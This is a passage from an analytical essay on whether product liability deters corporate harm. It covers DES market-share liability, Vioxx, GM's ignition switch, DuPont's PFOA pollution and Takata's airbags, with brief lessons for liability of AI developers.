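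Instead the court invented market-share liability. A plaintiff has to sue companies that together sold a "substantial" share of the drug, and each pays a part of the damages equal to its own share. A company escapes if it can prove it didn't make the pills in question, as one did by showing that it started making DES only after Sindell was born. Suppose a company with 20 percent of the market faces 1,000 daughters with losses of $1 million each. It pays each of them $200,000, or $200 million in total, which is what it would have owed if its own 200 victims had been able to identify it.

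Justice Richardson objected in his dissent that a company could now have to pay even though it very probably had nothing to do with the plaintiff's injury. He also complained that the majority never defined "substantial," and that companies that California's courts could reach would pay for those they couldn't.

The rule was a clever way to compensate people harmed by DES, but it came too late to deter the drug's manufacturers. The court announced it nine years after the FDA had told companies to stop selling DES for miscarriage, so no manufacturer in the 1950s could have planned around it. The rule can influence companies that make interchangeable products today, if they expect their own state's courts to apply it.

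### Vioxx, from trial signal to settlement

Only Merck made Vioxx, a painkiller that raised the risk of heart attacks, so victims who linked their injury to the drug knew whom to sue. But heart attacks are common, and a doctor who sees one in an elderly patient with arthritis has little reason to suspect a painkiller.

Vioxx went on sale in May 1999. Older painkillers can cause fatal stomach bleeding, and Merck wanted to show that its drug was gentler. *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021) describes Merck's trial, VIGOR, which randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to Vioxx or an older drug, naproxen. Patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems, but 0.4 percent of them had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent of those on naproxen.

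The article on the trial appeared in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000. It gave the stomach results as the risk on Vioxx relative to naproxen, but the heart results as the risk on naproxen relative to Vioxx, so readers saw a relative risk of 0.2 instead of one close to 5. It also suggested that naproxen protected the heart. An FDA reviewer pointed out in February 2001 that no placebo-controlled trial supported that idea.

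Merck went on selling Vioxx for more than three years after that, with sales of over $2.5 billion a year. Routine medical records took longer than VIGOR to reveal the danger. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* analyzed British records and found that the link became statistically significant only in the drug's third year on the market. The estimated increase in risk was about the same in the second year, but there wasn't yet enough data to rule out chance.

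The APPROVe trial, which ended sales of Vioxx, tested whether the drug could prevent growths in the colon. It compared Vioxx with a placebo, so naproxen could not explain any difference in results. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports 46 dangerous blood clots or similar events on Vioxx and 26 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on September 30, 2004. Merck's *2004 Annual Report* estimates that about 20 million Americans had taken it.

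In *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005), the FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues then studied patients in California. The odds of serious heart disease were 1.59 times as high on Vioxx as on Celebrex, its main rival, and 3.58 times as high at doses above 25 milligrams a day. They also found that naproxen did not protect the heart. They estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

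The standard of proof matters a great deal at those odds. If they are right, Vioxx caused about 37 percent of the heart disease cases among all its users and about 72 percent among those on high doses. A court that had only these figures, and required proof that the drug more likely than not caused a patient's illness, would compensate the high-dose patients and deny compensation to most of the others.

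Merck fought the cases one at a time. The first jury awarded a Texas widow $253 million in August 2005, but state limits on damages cut the award to about $26 million. After that Merck won more often than it lost, with 12 verdicts in its favor and five against, according to Pink Sheet's *Merck’s Novel Vioxx Settlement May Set Standard To Resolve Litigation*.

Parloff (2007) reports in *Merck's $4.8 billion Vioxx settlement* that Merck waited three years after the withdrawal to settle, until by its own estimate the time limit for suing had passed in 42 states. By then it knew roughly how many claims it faced. There were 26,600 suits on behalf of about 47,000 groups of plaintiffs. In November 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion. To qualify, claimants needed medical proof of a heart attack or stroke, a record of at least 30 pills, and evidence that they had probably still been taking them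 in the two weeks before they fell ill.

### Was $4.85 billion a lot?

| Compared with | Amount | Settlement as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| One year of Vioxx sales | $2.5 billion | 194% |
| All of Merck's sales in 2004 | $22.9 billion | 21% |
| Analysts' earlier predictions of the cost | $10–25 billion | 19–49% |
| Harm, on a deliberately low estimate | $24 billion | 20% |

The predictions come from Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt professor talks about Vioxx settlement* (2007). The estimate of harm uses the low end of Graham's range, assumes that 27 percent of the cases were fatal, as in his Californian data, and values each death at $1 million and survivors' injuries at zero. A higher, more realistic value for a life would make the settlement a much smaller share of the harm.

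Graham's estimate may be too high, which would make the share larger. Bartkus (2019), in *The Cost to Society of Pharmaceutical Mass Tort Litigation*, argues that nearly all painkillers of this broad type, except perhaps naproxen, now appear to carry a similar risk to the heart. If so, many patients would have been in similar danger on another drug. Bartkus also estimates that Merck spent about $10 billion in total on the withdrawal, the lawsuits and the investigations. That is close to $2 billion for each of the drug's five years on the market, which may well have been more than the profit on Vioxx.

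So the total cost was large enough to matter to a company that foresaw it. In 2000, though, the settlement was seven years away and far from certain. Discounted at 7 percent a year, the $4.85 billion paid in 2007 was worth about $3 billion in 2000. If Merck had put the chance of paying it at 20 percent, the expected cost would have been about $600 million, or three months of Vioxx sales.

The threat of lawsuits may have had more influence in 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial had made the danger hard to dispute. Merck's chief executive said the company could have kept selling Vioxx with a new warning, according to KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*, but Merck withdrew it. A few months later, FDA advisers voted 17 to 15 that the drug's benefits still justified selling it. Merck attributed the withdrawal to its commitment to patients,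 but any company in that position would also have known that a jury would be likely to blame it for each new heart attack.

### Safer drugs or fewer drugs?

American courts generally accept that useful drugs have unavoidable dangers, so they rarely fault a drug's design. Nearly all suits allege that the manufacturer failed to warn doctors about a risk it knew or should have known about. Liability can therefore push a drug company to disclose what it knows, but it gives the company less reason to look for a safer molecule.

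Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues (2014), in *Unintended Consequences of Products Liability*, studied how changes in a state's liability rules for drug companies affect prescribing. They used insurance claims for 1,227 drugs from 1997 to 2007 and compared states that introduced or repealed caps on punitive damages with states that didn't. Exposing drug companies to more liability had no significant effect on the number of prescriptions where another cap already protected doctors from large malpractice awards, but increased it by more than 20 percent where doctors were exposed too.

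The explanation is that doctors and drug companies share the blame. A patient who sues over a missing warning needs the doctor to testify that the label was unclear. When the company can pay more than the doctor, the patient's lawyer has a reason to accept little from the doctor in return for that testimony. Malpractice claims against plastic surgeons fit this account. Surgeons paid on about 11.5 percent of claims that didn't involve breast implants, but on only 1.2 percent of claims over ruptured implants. Doctors who expect the manufacturer to take the blame can prescribe more freely.

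Helland and colleagues measured prescriptions, not injuries, and some of the extra prescriptions may have helped patients. Their comparison of states also misses most of any effect that liability has on drug manufacturers, because a company that sells in fifty states won't rewrite its warnings when one of them changes its law.

The best evidence that liability can drive away useful drugs comes from vaccines. The Supreme Court recalled in a 2011 opinion that two of the three American manufacturers of the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus had stopped making it (Mondaq quotes part of the passage). Shortages followed in 1984 when the third had production problems. Congress responded in 1986 with a law that sends injured patients first to a federal fund, paid for by a tax on each dose. Patients don't have to prove that anyone was careless. If the injury is on an official list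 and appears within a set time after the vaccination, the program presumes that the vaccine caused it.

Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2009), in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*, found that the price of the vaccine, excluding the tax, fell by 34 percent after the program began in 1988, while prices of vaccines that had attracted few lawsuits stayed level or rose. They also compared reports of bad reactions and found no sign that vaccines introduced after the change were more dangerous than older ones. They concluded that where the FDA already enforces a safety standard, liability may only make drugs more expensive.

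The price evidence is good, but the safety evidence is weak because it relies on reports of bad reactions. Anyone can file a report, and nobody checks whether the vaccine caused the reaction. The newer whooping cough vaccine looks almost twice as dangerous in these reports as the one it replaced, although the paper describes the newer one as safer. Since the reports are misleading here, we can't use them to rule out a loss of safety elsewhere.

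Vaccines may also be an unusual case. Garber (2013), in *Economic Effects of Product Liability and Other Litigation*, reviewed the evidence on drugs and found that almost all plausible examples of lost products and higher prices date from before 1990. Drugs continued to injure large numbers of people through the 1990s and 2000s, and some cases had tens of thousands of claimants. Garber concludes that nobody can determine whether the benefits of drug liability exceed its costs.

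### Suing over a drug the FDA approved

The FDA approves both a drug and the wording of its label, so manufacturers have argued that a state jury shouldn't be able to find that label inadequate. They rely on preemption, the rule that federal law overrides state law, including state tort claims. The FDA took the manufacturers' side in 2006.

The Supreme Court rejected the argument for brand-name drugs in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Federal rules let a brand-name manufacturer strengthen a warning without waiting for the FDA's permission, so Wyeth could have obeyed both federal and state law. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court reached the opposite result for generic drugs, whose manufacturers have to copy the brand-name label and can't strengthen its warnings on their own.

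Each decision makes sense given what the manufacturer was allowed to do, but together they leave a gap in liability. If two patients suffer the same injury from the same chemical, only the one whose pharmacist supplied the brand-name version can sue the manufacturer over the warning. Once most patients take the generic, the brand-name company sells few of the pills but still controls the label, which the generic companies cannot change on their own.

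The case for letting juries second-guess the FDA depends on who knows more about a drug's risks. The FDA gets most of its information from trials before approval, which usually include a few thousand patients. After approval, the manufacturer is often the first to hear of problems, and a lawsuit can force it to hand over its files. Berman uses internal Merck emails that became public through the Vioxx suits to argue that the company's scientists knew of the risk while it was promoting the drug. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* describes another trial, ADVANTAGE, whose published results left out some patients who had died. The trial article's lead author later said Merck had written the first draft.

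This is the strongest point in favor of drug liability, but Vioxx supports it only in part. The FDA already had the full VIGOR data, including a graph of heart attacks over time that the journal article omitted. The documents that shocked the public came out mainly after Vioxx had left the market, too late to protect anyone who took it. They may have protected patients taking other drugs, since a company that expects outsiders to read its emails has more reason to report bad results promptly. Garber thinks liability discourages companies from withholding safety information from the FDA and doctors.

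### What carries over to AI

Identifying the manufacturer should often be easier for AI than it was for DES. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can record what each user asked and what the model answered. If the health assistant in the earlier example recommends ten times the right dose, the log may make it possible to identify the developer in minutes, whereas Sindell could never prove which company made the DES her mother took. This advantage disappears when people download a model and run it themselves, because the developer then has no record of its use. Market-share liability would work poorly in these cases because it depends on products being interchangeable, and two AI models can respond very differently to the same request.

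Logs are much less help with the Vioxx problem. Suppose depressed people who confide in a chatbot have a somewhat higher suicide rate. The logs would show what the chatbot wrote to each of them, but not which of them would have lived if they hadn't used it. Only a comparison with similar people who didn't use the chatbot could show that it raises the risk at all. If it less than doubled the risk, no family could win its case on statistics alone.

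Timing may also work against victims. DES stayed on the market for thirty years with the same formula, whereas AI developers often replace a model within months. If the harm takes three years to show up in medical records, as it did for Vioxx in Britain, the model that caused it may no longer be in use, and its successor may behave differently. A lawsuit could still make the developer pay, but it would come too late to get the dangerous model withdrawn.

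A developer also has some choice about how long it keeps its logs. A victim can use them to prove his case, and the developer can use them to find and fix the fault, but a company worried mainly about lawsuits may prefer to delete them early. The threat of liability could therefore make harm harder to trace unless the law requires developers to keep logs.

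## Will the company act on what it knows? The GM ignition switch

The threat of a lawsuit can deter a company only if someone there reacts to it. At General Motors (GM), engineers knew that some of the company's small cars stalled, investigators knew that the airbags in those cars sometimes failed, and lawyers knew that people hurt in them were suing, but GM didn't recall the cars until 2014.

The fullest account of the case is Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014). GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents. He summarized the findings for the Senate in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014).

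### From a weak switch to a recall

In 2002 a GM engineer approved an ignition switch that turned far more easily than the company's specification allowed. GM put it in the Saturn Ion and then the Chevrolet Cobalt. If the driver bumped the switch or hung a heavy key ring from it, the key could slip from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags stopped working.

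GM's engineers knew about the stalls from the start of production, but they treated them as a matter of "convenience," not safety. Valukas found that the engineers who investigated the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 didn't understand that turning the key to "accessory" disabled the airbags. Several committees therefore debated whether any repair was worth the money. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) cites a news report that a manager in 2005 put the price of a better switch at 90 cents a car plus $400,000 for machinery. At those prices, better switches for all 2.6 million cars that GM eventually recalled would have cost less than $3 million.

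In 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorized a stiffer one but kept the old part number. Investigators later saw that the crash data were very different before and after the 2008 model year, but they couldn't explain why, because the records showed no change to the switch. When they asked the engineer, he said he had never changed the switch.

By 2007 GM's staff had begun to notice airbags failing in Cobalt crashes, and people outside the company had already linked the failures to the ignition switch. That year GM estimated that a recall would cost $100 million, as its chief executive, Mary Barra, later told Congress. Victims and their families sued, and GM settled cases confidentially. By 2011 its outside lawyers were warning that a jury might add punitive damages because GM had left the problem alone for so long.

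In 2013, an expert working for a law firm that was suing GM finally solved the puzzle. He X-rayed two switches from different model years and found that they didn't match, as MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) recounts. GM took another ten months to start the recall, partly because nobody promptly told the recall committee about the deaths. GM reported the defect to the federal road safety agency on February 7, 2014.

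### The deaths and the bill

GM at first attributed 13 deaths to the switch. It then hired Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer who specializes in compensation funds, to run one for victims. His final count was 124 deaths and 275 injuries, and the fund paid $594.5 million, including at least $1 million for each death, according to CNNMoney (2015).

The two counts differ because GM included only deaths that it had linked to the defect, while Feinberg invited claims from the public. Fortune (2015) reported that he received 4,343 claims and rejected 91 percent of them. The total also depends on what counts as the defect. A count based on failed airbags would leave out a driver who lost power steering, hit a truck and died in a crash that no airbag would have made survivable. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* cites a much larger number, the 2,004 death and injury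 claims that GM had reported to the regulator for the recalled models through 2013. But the switch may have played no part in many of the crashes behind those claims.

The regulator fined GM $35 million, the most the law allowed, for failing to report the defect. Viscusi compares this with the $9.1 million that the Department of Transportation considers worth spending to prevent one death. At that value, even 13 deaths amount to a loss of $118 million, more than three times the fine and more than GM's own estimate of what the recall would have cost. The loss from 124 deaths is $1.1 billion, although a recall in 2007 would have been too late for some of the victims.

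GM also paid $900 million to settle a criminal case with the Justice Department. By September 2016 its penalties and settlements over the switch totaled roughly $2 billion, according to Fortune (2016), even though its 2009 bankruptcy gave it some protection from older claims.

### Where the warning stopped

Liability partly worked at GM. Lawsuits brought the company news of the defect and an expert opinion that it could become very expensive. GM was also organized in a way that could have helped it act on this information. According to the ACC Docket, a magazine for in-house lawyers, one group of GM's lawyers handled safety issues, another handled product liability suits, and members of both sat on the committees that decided which cases to settle.

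Valukas concluded that the lawyers failed to give the investigation any urgency. They treated the cases as routine and didn't alert GM's general counsel, who could have taken the matter to the top of the company. Valukas found that Barra and other top executives knew few details about the switch.

GM's engineers were no better at turning information into decisions. Insurance Journal (2014) mentions a product safety team that tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company parking lot. GM had many committees for finding and fixing defects, but their duties overlapped so much that none was responsible for making sure a repair happened. Employees called the results the "GM nod," when everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan that nobody intended to carry out, and the "GM salute," when they crossed their arms and pointed at each other.

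GM fired several of the lawyers, and the law professor Bradley Wendel, reviewing the report for Jotwell, lays out a defense of them. They weren't covering anything up. When lawyers working on the Cobalt cases asked why there had been no recall, they were told that the engineering department was "acutely aware" of the problem and doing all it could. They had also asked for a further investigation, which stalled under an engineer who doubted that the switch was to blame. A litigator's job is to defend the client against a claim or settle it cheaply, not to tell the client how to run its business. Firing them also punished individuals for what was mostly an organizational failure.

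This is a decent defense of a junior litigator, but it works less well for the senior lawyers, who could have asked a second time. Wendel points out that they were experienced and that top management trusted them. Some ran committees that made decisions about recalls.

The Center for Auto Safety rejects much of Valukas's account. Valukas chaired a law firm that GM used as outside counsel, and the Center considers his report a corporate defense against criminal charges. It says stalling had already led to over 300 safety recalls in the industry, and that GM had once lost a major court case on this point. In a letter to Valukas, the Center for Auto Safety (2014) argued that he had left out documents showing that GM's top management considered stalling a safety defect. If so, the engineers' ignorance about the airbags explains much less, because the stalls alone should have led to a recall.

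### Couldn't calculate, or calculated too well

Valukas's account is a case of organizational irrationality, in which a company fails to act in its own interest because knowledge, incentives and authority are split among its staff. Suppose a better switch would cost the engineering department $300,000 a year and, starting five years later, save the legal department $5 million a year in settlements. The company should buy it. But the engineering manager sees only the cost, the lawyer sees only crashes that look unrelated, and both may have moved to other jobs by the time the savings arrive. If the company treats settlements as a normal cost of selling cars, nobody will ask what is causing them.

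The rival explanation is that companies ignore hazards because doing so is profitable. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) makes the best-documented case for it, using thousands of internal documents from the chemical company DuPont. For six decades, DuPont's Teflon plant in West Virginia released a chemical called PFOA. By 1984, DuPont's staff knew that PFOA was toxic, accumulated in human blood and had reached the local drinking water. That May, the heads of DuPont's business units met to decide whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it but install an incinerator to reduce the pollution, or carry on as before. They chose to carry on, although they understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, and DuPont later more than doubled production.

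Shapira and Zingales reconstruct the decision in 1984 dollars:

| Item | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Building and running the incinerator | $18.8 million |
| Harm to neighbors' health, on a low estimate | $369 million |
| Penalties and settlements DuPont eventually paid | about $100 million |

From society's standpoint, the incinerator was clearly worth the money. DuPont eventually paid about $1.1 billion, nearly all of it in 2005 and 2017. Discounted to 1984 at the 9.8 percent interest rate of the time, those payments were worth only about $100 million. So even if the executives had foreseen the whole bill, they would have expected the incinerator to save DuPont money only if they thought the chance of having to pay was more than about 19 percent.

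Shapira and Zingales think that the executives would have put it lower, because DuPont's punishment depended on four pieces of bad luck. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the neighbors' case. DuPont's own lawyers had written candid emails without realizing that the other side could get them. A West Virginia court had just allowed people to sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The plaintiffs' lawyers spent settlement money on a health study of about 65,000 people, which linked PFOA to six diseases. If each had a 50 percent chance, the chance of all four was about 6 percent.

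That argument is weaker than it looks. It counts only the chance of DuPont being caught in this particular way, but a different lawyer, a regulator or an employee might have exposed the pollution, and the executives would have had to worry about all these risks together. Including them makes polluting look less attractive. The calculation also assumes that an incinerator would have spared DuPont the entire bill, including the part for pollution before 1984, and correcting this makes polluting look more attractive. The delay in payment matters more than either correction. If DuPont had paid ten years sooner, the bill would have been worth $255 million in 1984, and the incinerator would have been the cheaper choice if the chance of being caught was above 7.4 percent.

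The documents don't contain this calculation either. The memo on the 1984 meeting left out key findings and recorded a consensus that PFOA was no health hazard at low levels. The lawyer who sued DuPont questioned its chief executive under oath and came away thinking the executive hadn't known the worst of it. So knowledge was divided within DuPont too, and the argument that it made a cold calculation rests on the decision having made financial sense, since no one is on record making it for that reason.

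### How to tell them apart

The price of a precaution that a company refused helps show whether it was weighing repairs against lawsuits. A company that does so will skip a repair that costs more than the lawsuits it prevents, but it will make a very cheap one. GM passed up a 90-cent switch. The case for a recall in 2007 is less clear, but the calculation still favors it. Discounted at 7 percent, a $2 billion bill around 2015 was worth about $1.2 billion in 2007. If a recall could have avoided that bill, spending $100 million on one made sense as long as the chance of facing the bill was above about 9 percent.

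It also matters who received the warning. At DuPont, the executives who could have stopped the pollution knew that the company's lawyers and doctors wanted to stop it, but they decided to let it continue. If Valukas is right, the warning at GM never reached executives at that level. The Center's claim about top management is important because, if proven, it would make GM look much more like DuPont.

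A third kind of evidence is how the company reacts when the legal threat grows. A company that tracks its expected liability should act faster when its lawyers start warning of punitive damages, but GM hardly changed pace after 2011. Researchers could look for this response across an industry by checking whether companies recall products sooner after a court makes large awards easier to win.

The absence of a damning memo is weaker evidence, because a company that weighs costs carefully may leave no record of doing so. DuPont, for example, had a lawyer run workshops on what employees shouldn't write down about PFOA. *'The GM nod,' 'The GM salute' and a clash of cultures* (2014) quotes a passage in which Valukas himself couldn't rule out that cost-cutting had contributed to GM's delay.

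The remedy depends on the answer. If companies weigh the profits from unsafe conduct against the expected liability, the law should make that conduct less profitable. Shapira and Zingales would reward employees who report pollution to the authorities, which raises the chance of getting caught. They would also charge realistic interest on damages, so that a company gains nothing by dragging out a case. They are wary of raising penalties alone, because a company that expects a larger penalty has more reason to hide the evidence. In 1991, DuPont's scientists asked for money to study PFOA's effects, and the company decided to "do the study after we are sued."

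If the problem is that knowledge is split within the company, larger damages may only lead the same committee to approve larger settlements in the same way. The law then has to get the warning to someone who can act on it. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, have moved in this direction by letting shareholders sue directors who failed to monitor a central safety risk. After the crashes of Boeing's 737 Max airliner, shareholders used this doctrine to obtain 44,000 internal documents. But in 2025 the state's legislature restricted shareholders' access to company records, which makes such suits harder.

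Weil's proposal for AI depends on changing how much a developer expects to pay in damages. That could work on a developer that behaves as DuPont seems to have done. At a developer that behaves like GM, doubling the damages might not stop a safety team's warning from stalling in a committee and resurfacing years later as evidence.

### Punished for doing the arithmetic

Nobody at GM seems to have weighed the cost of a recall against the lives it would save, and Viscusi thinks this is because juries taught carmakers not to.

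In a 1973 memo, a GM analyst estimated that preventing deaths in fuel fires was worth $2.20 per new car. He valued each life at $200,000, roughly what courts awarded at the time. Moving the fuel tank to a safer place would have cost $8.59 per car. The memo came out in court when six people sued GM over severe burns they suffered after a drunk driver hit their Chevrolet Malibu from behind. In 1999 a jury awarded them $107.6 million in compensatory damages and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. One juror said the company saw people as "just like numbers."

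The memo's real flaw was that it valued lives by what courts award in compensation, which mostly replaces lost income and is far less than people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. Using the value economists were using by the time of the trial, about $7 million per life, Viscusi finds that a safer tank was worth $77 a car. A proper analysis would have favored moving the tank.

The jury may therefore have been angry about the low value placed on life rather than the analysis itself. Viscusi tested this with mock jurors, who read about a carmaker that had declined to spend $40 million on a design change that would have saved ten lives, or $4 million per life.

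| What the carmaker had done | Median punitive award |
|---|---|
| No analysis | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, as the regulator did | $10 million |

The company in the last row fared worst, even though it had followed the government's own method. Viscusi suspects that jurors treated the $3 million figure as a starting point they had to exceed. In a follow-up study, the median award fell back to $1 million when jurors also read that similar analyses had led the company to make its cars safer in other ways, but 76 percent of them still wanted to punish the company.

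An internal GM memo told employees to avoid words such as "defect," "dangerous," "safety," "deathtrap" and "Titanic" in reports. Viscusi calls it a reasonable hypothesis that fear of juries produced this caution about wording, but he concedes that nobody has established the link. The memo is equally consistent with a company hiding dangers it knew about. Whatever the motive, the memo probably skewed GM's decisions, because employees could still write that a recall would cost $100 million but would have struggled to describe the safety problem it would fix.

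Viscusi proposes a safe harbor, or legal protection, for companies that analyze safety features using the government's method and its value for a life. If the analysis showed that a feature wasn't worth its cost, the company could introduce the analysis at trial, but plaintiffs couldn't. If the analysis showed that the feature was worth its cost and the company left it out anyway, the company would have no protection.

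The line is in the right place, but a company doesn't know which side of it an analysis will fall on until the analysis is done. Managers who suspect that it will favor a fix still have a reason not to commission it. The company also chooses the estimate of how likely an accident is, which a court would find much harder to check than the value of a life. Viscusi suggests that regulators could eventually review and approve the analyses. That would help with checking the estimates, but managers would still have a reason to avoid doing an analysis at all.

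### Settling in secret

Because a settlement is a private contract, the two sides can agree to keep its terms and the evidence confidential. Judges can also seal documents in the court's files. Both practices can keep a warning from spreading, so the first family to sue over a stalled Cobalt might learn something about the switch that the next family's lawyer would have to discover again.

Some argue that a secret settlement can deter as well as a public one. Suppose publicity about one case would bring a company another $50 million in claims. The first plaintiff can demand a large part of that in return for silence, so the company still pays for much of the harm. They add that secrecy spares the courts many long trials.

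Shapira and Zingales reply that the plaintiff has to know how much the silence is worth. Someone whose cattle have died after drinking from a creek can't guess that thousands of neighbors have been drinking the same chemical. Paying for silence also leaves the public unwarned and does nothing about other companies that use similar products. After the first DuPont case made the documents public, people sued other manufacturers of PFOA and related chemicals. Shapira and Zingales would tax confidential settlements, with exemptions or lower rates for those that protect legitimate privacy.

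The research they cite gives some support to openness. Shapira analyzed prizewinning investigative journalism and found that most of it relied heavily on legal sources, such as court opinions and documents exchanged in lawsuits. That suggests secrecy keeps a good deal of information from the public, but Shapira didn't measure how many injuries the information would have prevented.

### Organizations that learn from being sued

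Hospitals seem to make better use of lawsuits than GM did. In *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform*, the law professor Joanna Schwartz (2013) examined whether malpractice suits stop doctors from being open about their mistakes. Her summary for UCLA reports that more than 95 percent of the hospitals in her study use information from lawsuits in their patient safety work.

Doctors and nurses often fail to report errors, and a lawsuit can reveal one that the hospital's own system missed. The investigation may also turn up details that incident forms leave out. A cluster of claims can point to a dangerous procedure or a badly run department, and hospitals use old case files for teaching. In a newspaper article about her study, Joanna Schwartz (2013) admits that lawsuits give a distorted picture, because few patients sue and the size of a payment may not reflect the merits of the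 claim. Hospitals told her they allow for this.

Much of this evidence is hospitals' own testimony that lawsuit data are useful, which doesn't show that they injure fewer patients. Most studies of damage caps found no change in the quality of care, so what hospitals learn may not depend much on the size of awards. Still, these hospitals offer a useful contrast with GM. Their risk managers and safety staff treat a claim as information about what went wrong. The law also requires them to tell patients about errors but keeps internal discussions of those errors confidential. This confidentiality resembles Viscusi's safe harbor, except that hospitals must disclose the error itself.

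GM got the same kind of information from the people suing it. An outsider working for the victims' side used an X-ray machine to find what GM's investigators had missed for years, which he could do because the law let that side examine the evidence. Without the lawsuit, the recall might have come even later. GM took ten months to act on his findings, whereas a hospital's safety staff would have had a reason to read them the week they arrived.

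## Can the company pay? Takata's airbags

GM could afford the roughly $2 billion that the ignition switch cost it, but Takata, a Japanese company that supplied most of the big carmakers, couldn't cover the costs of its defective airbags. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay all the damages it owes. The term applies to large companies with large debts as well as to companies with no assets.

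### Harm beyond what a company owns

Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) examines how companies behave when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. An electric utility worth $100 million, for example, may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage and spend too little on running it safely, because it expects to pay no more than it is worth.

Let *x* be the cost of care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident at that level of care, *L* the loss, and *y* the company's assets. The best level of care for society minimizes *x + p(x)L*. Under strict liability, a company whose assets are smaller than the loss minimizes *x + p(x)y*, so a larger loss would not lead it to take more care.

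Suppose a company has $1 billion, and spending *x* million dollars on care cuts the chance of an accident to 10/(1 + *x*) percent.

| Possible harm | Best spending for society | What the company spends |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $9 million | $9 million |
| $10 billion | $31 million | $9 million |
| $100 billion | $99 million | $9 million |
| $1 trillion | $315 million | $9 million |

The company takes the same amount of care as the possible harm grows, even though it ought to take more. In the $100 billion row, it leaves a 1 percent chance of disaster. Spending another $90 million would have cut that chance to 0.1 percent and reduced the expected harm to society by $900 million.

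A negligence rule, under which a careful company owes nothing, deters better. If this company is negligent, its best option is to spend $9 million on safety and accept a 1 percent chance of losing $1 billion, for an expected total of $19 million. It will therefore meet any standard of care that costs less than $19 million. In this example, that covers harms of up to $4 billion, four times the company's assets. For larger harms, the company prefers to be negligent.

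Shavell treats care as effort that doesn't use up the company's money. MacMinn's *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002) shows that this assumption affects which of the two rules produces more care. When care costs money, a company heading for bankruptcy pays for it partly with money its victims would otherwise have received, so precautions cost the company less than they appear to. That reduces the problem somewhat, but not by much when the harm is a hundred times the company's assets.

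### How Takata came to owe more than it had

An airbag inflator burns a chemical propellant to fill the bag with gas. According to Car News Cafe's *Takata To Plead Guilty In $1B in Criminal Penalties*, Takata began developing inflators that used ammonium nitrate as the main propellant in the late 1990s. Years of heat and humidity can degrade that chemical until it explodes with too much force, bursting its metal canister and firing pieces of the metal at the people in the car.

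Takata hid the fact that its inflators did not meet the specifications it had agreed with carmakers. According to the Justice Department's *Takata Corporation Pleads Guilty, Sentenced to Pay $1 Billion in Criminal Penalties*, the company admitted supplying false and manipulated test data from 2000 to 2015. Its executives kept withholding the real data after inflators had begun to rupture and kill people.

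Large-scale recalls began in 2013. Carrier Management (2025) reports at least 28 deaths in the United States, at least 36 worldwide, and more than 400 injured Americans. The federal road safety agency counts about 67 million recalled airbags from 19 carmakers and calls the recall the largest vehicle recall in its history, according to EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion*.

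In January 2017 Takata agreed to plead guilty to wire fraud, and the Justice Department announced charges against three of its executives. The company entered its plea in February and filed for bankruptcy that June. Tokyo Shoko Research, a Japanese credit research firm, estimated Takata's total liabilities at 1.7 trillion yen, or about $15 billion. A rival, Key Safety Systems, bought most of the business for about $1.6 billion, roughly a tenth of the estimated liabilities.

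Takata fits the first half of Shavell's argument, that creditors can't collect money a company doesn't have, better than the second half. Takata was a large, solvent supplier when it chose the propellant, and its managers need not have considered the limits of their liability. They had a simpler motive for faking test results, which was to keep selling inflators. But the case shows that a company can look able to pay when it makes an unsafe decision and be judgment-proof by the time it owes damages.

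### Who got the money

Of the $1 billion criminal penalty, carmakers got $850 million, 6.8 times the $125 million set aside for people with shrapnel wounds. The government kept the remaining $25 million as a fine.

This followed from the crime prosecutors chose to charge. Takata pleaded guilty to defrauding its customers, the carmakers. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Claimant's Motion for Reconsideration*, the judge explained that the injured were not legally victims of the fraud and received restitution only because the plea agreement provided for it. Each claimant still had to prove causation despite the guilty plea, and in the same order the judge turned down the family of a woman who died after a 2008 crash because they hadn't shown that her airbag went off late.

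The carmakers' share of $850 million came to less than $13 for each of the 67 million airbags. Gardner Web's *Takata Will Pay U.S. Carmakers $182 Million for Airbag Inflator Recalls* reports that Honda received $122 million from the fund and was recalling 16.3 million inflators. That works out to about $7.50 per inflator, too little to pay for a new part and a mechanic's time. If each replacement cost $100, the whole recall cost $6.7 billion and the fund covered about an eighth of it. The carmakers paid the rest, since they have to provide the repairs free of charge. Eight of them also settled consumers' lawsuits for more than $1.5 billion in total, according to Podhurst Orseck's *Eight Automakers Reach More Than $1.5 Billion in Settlements*.

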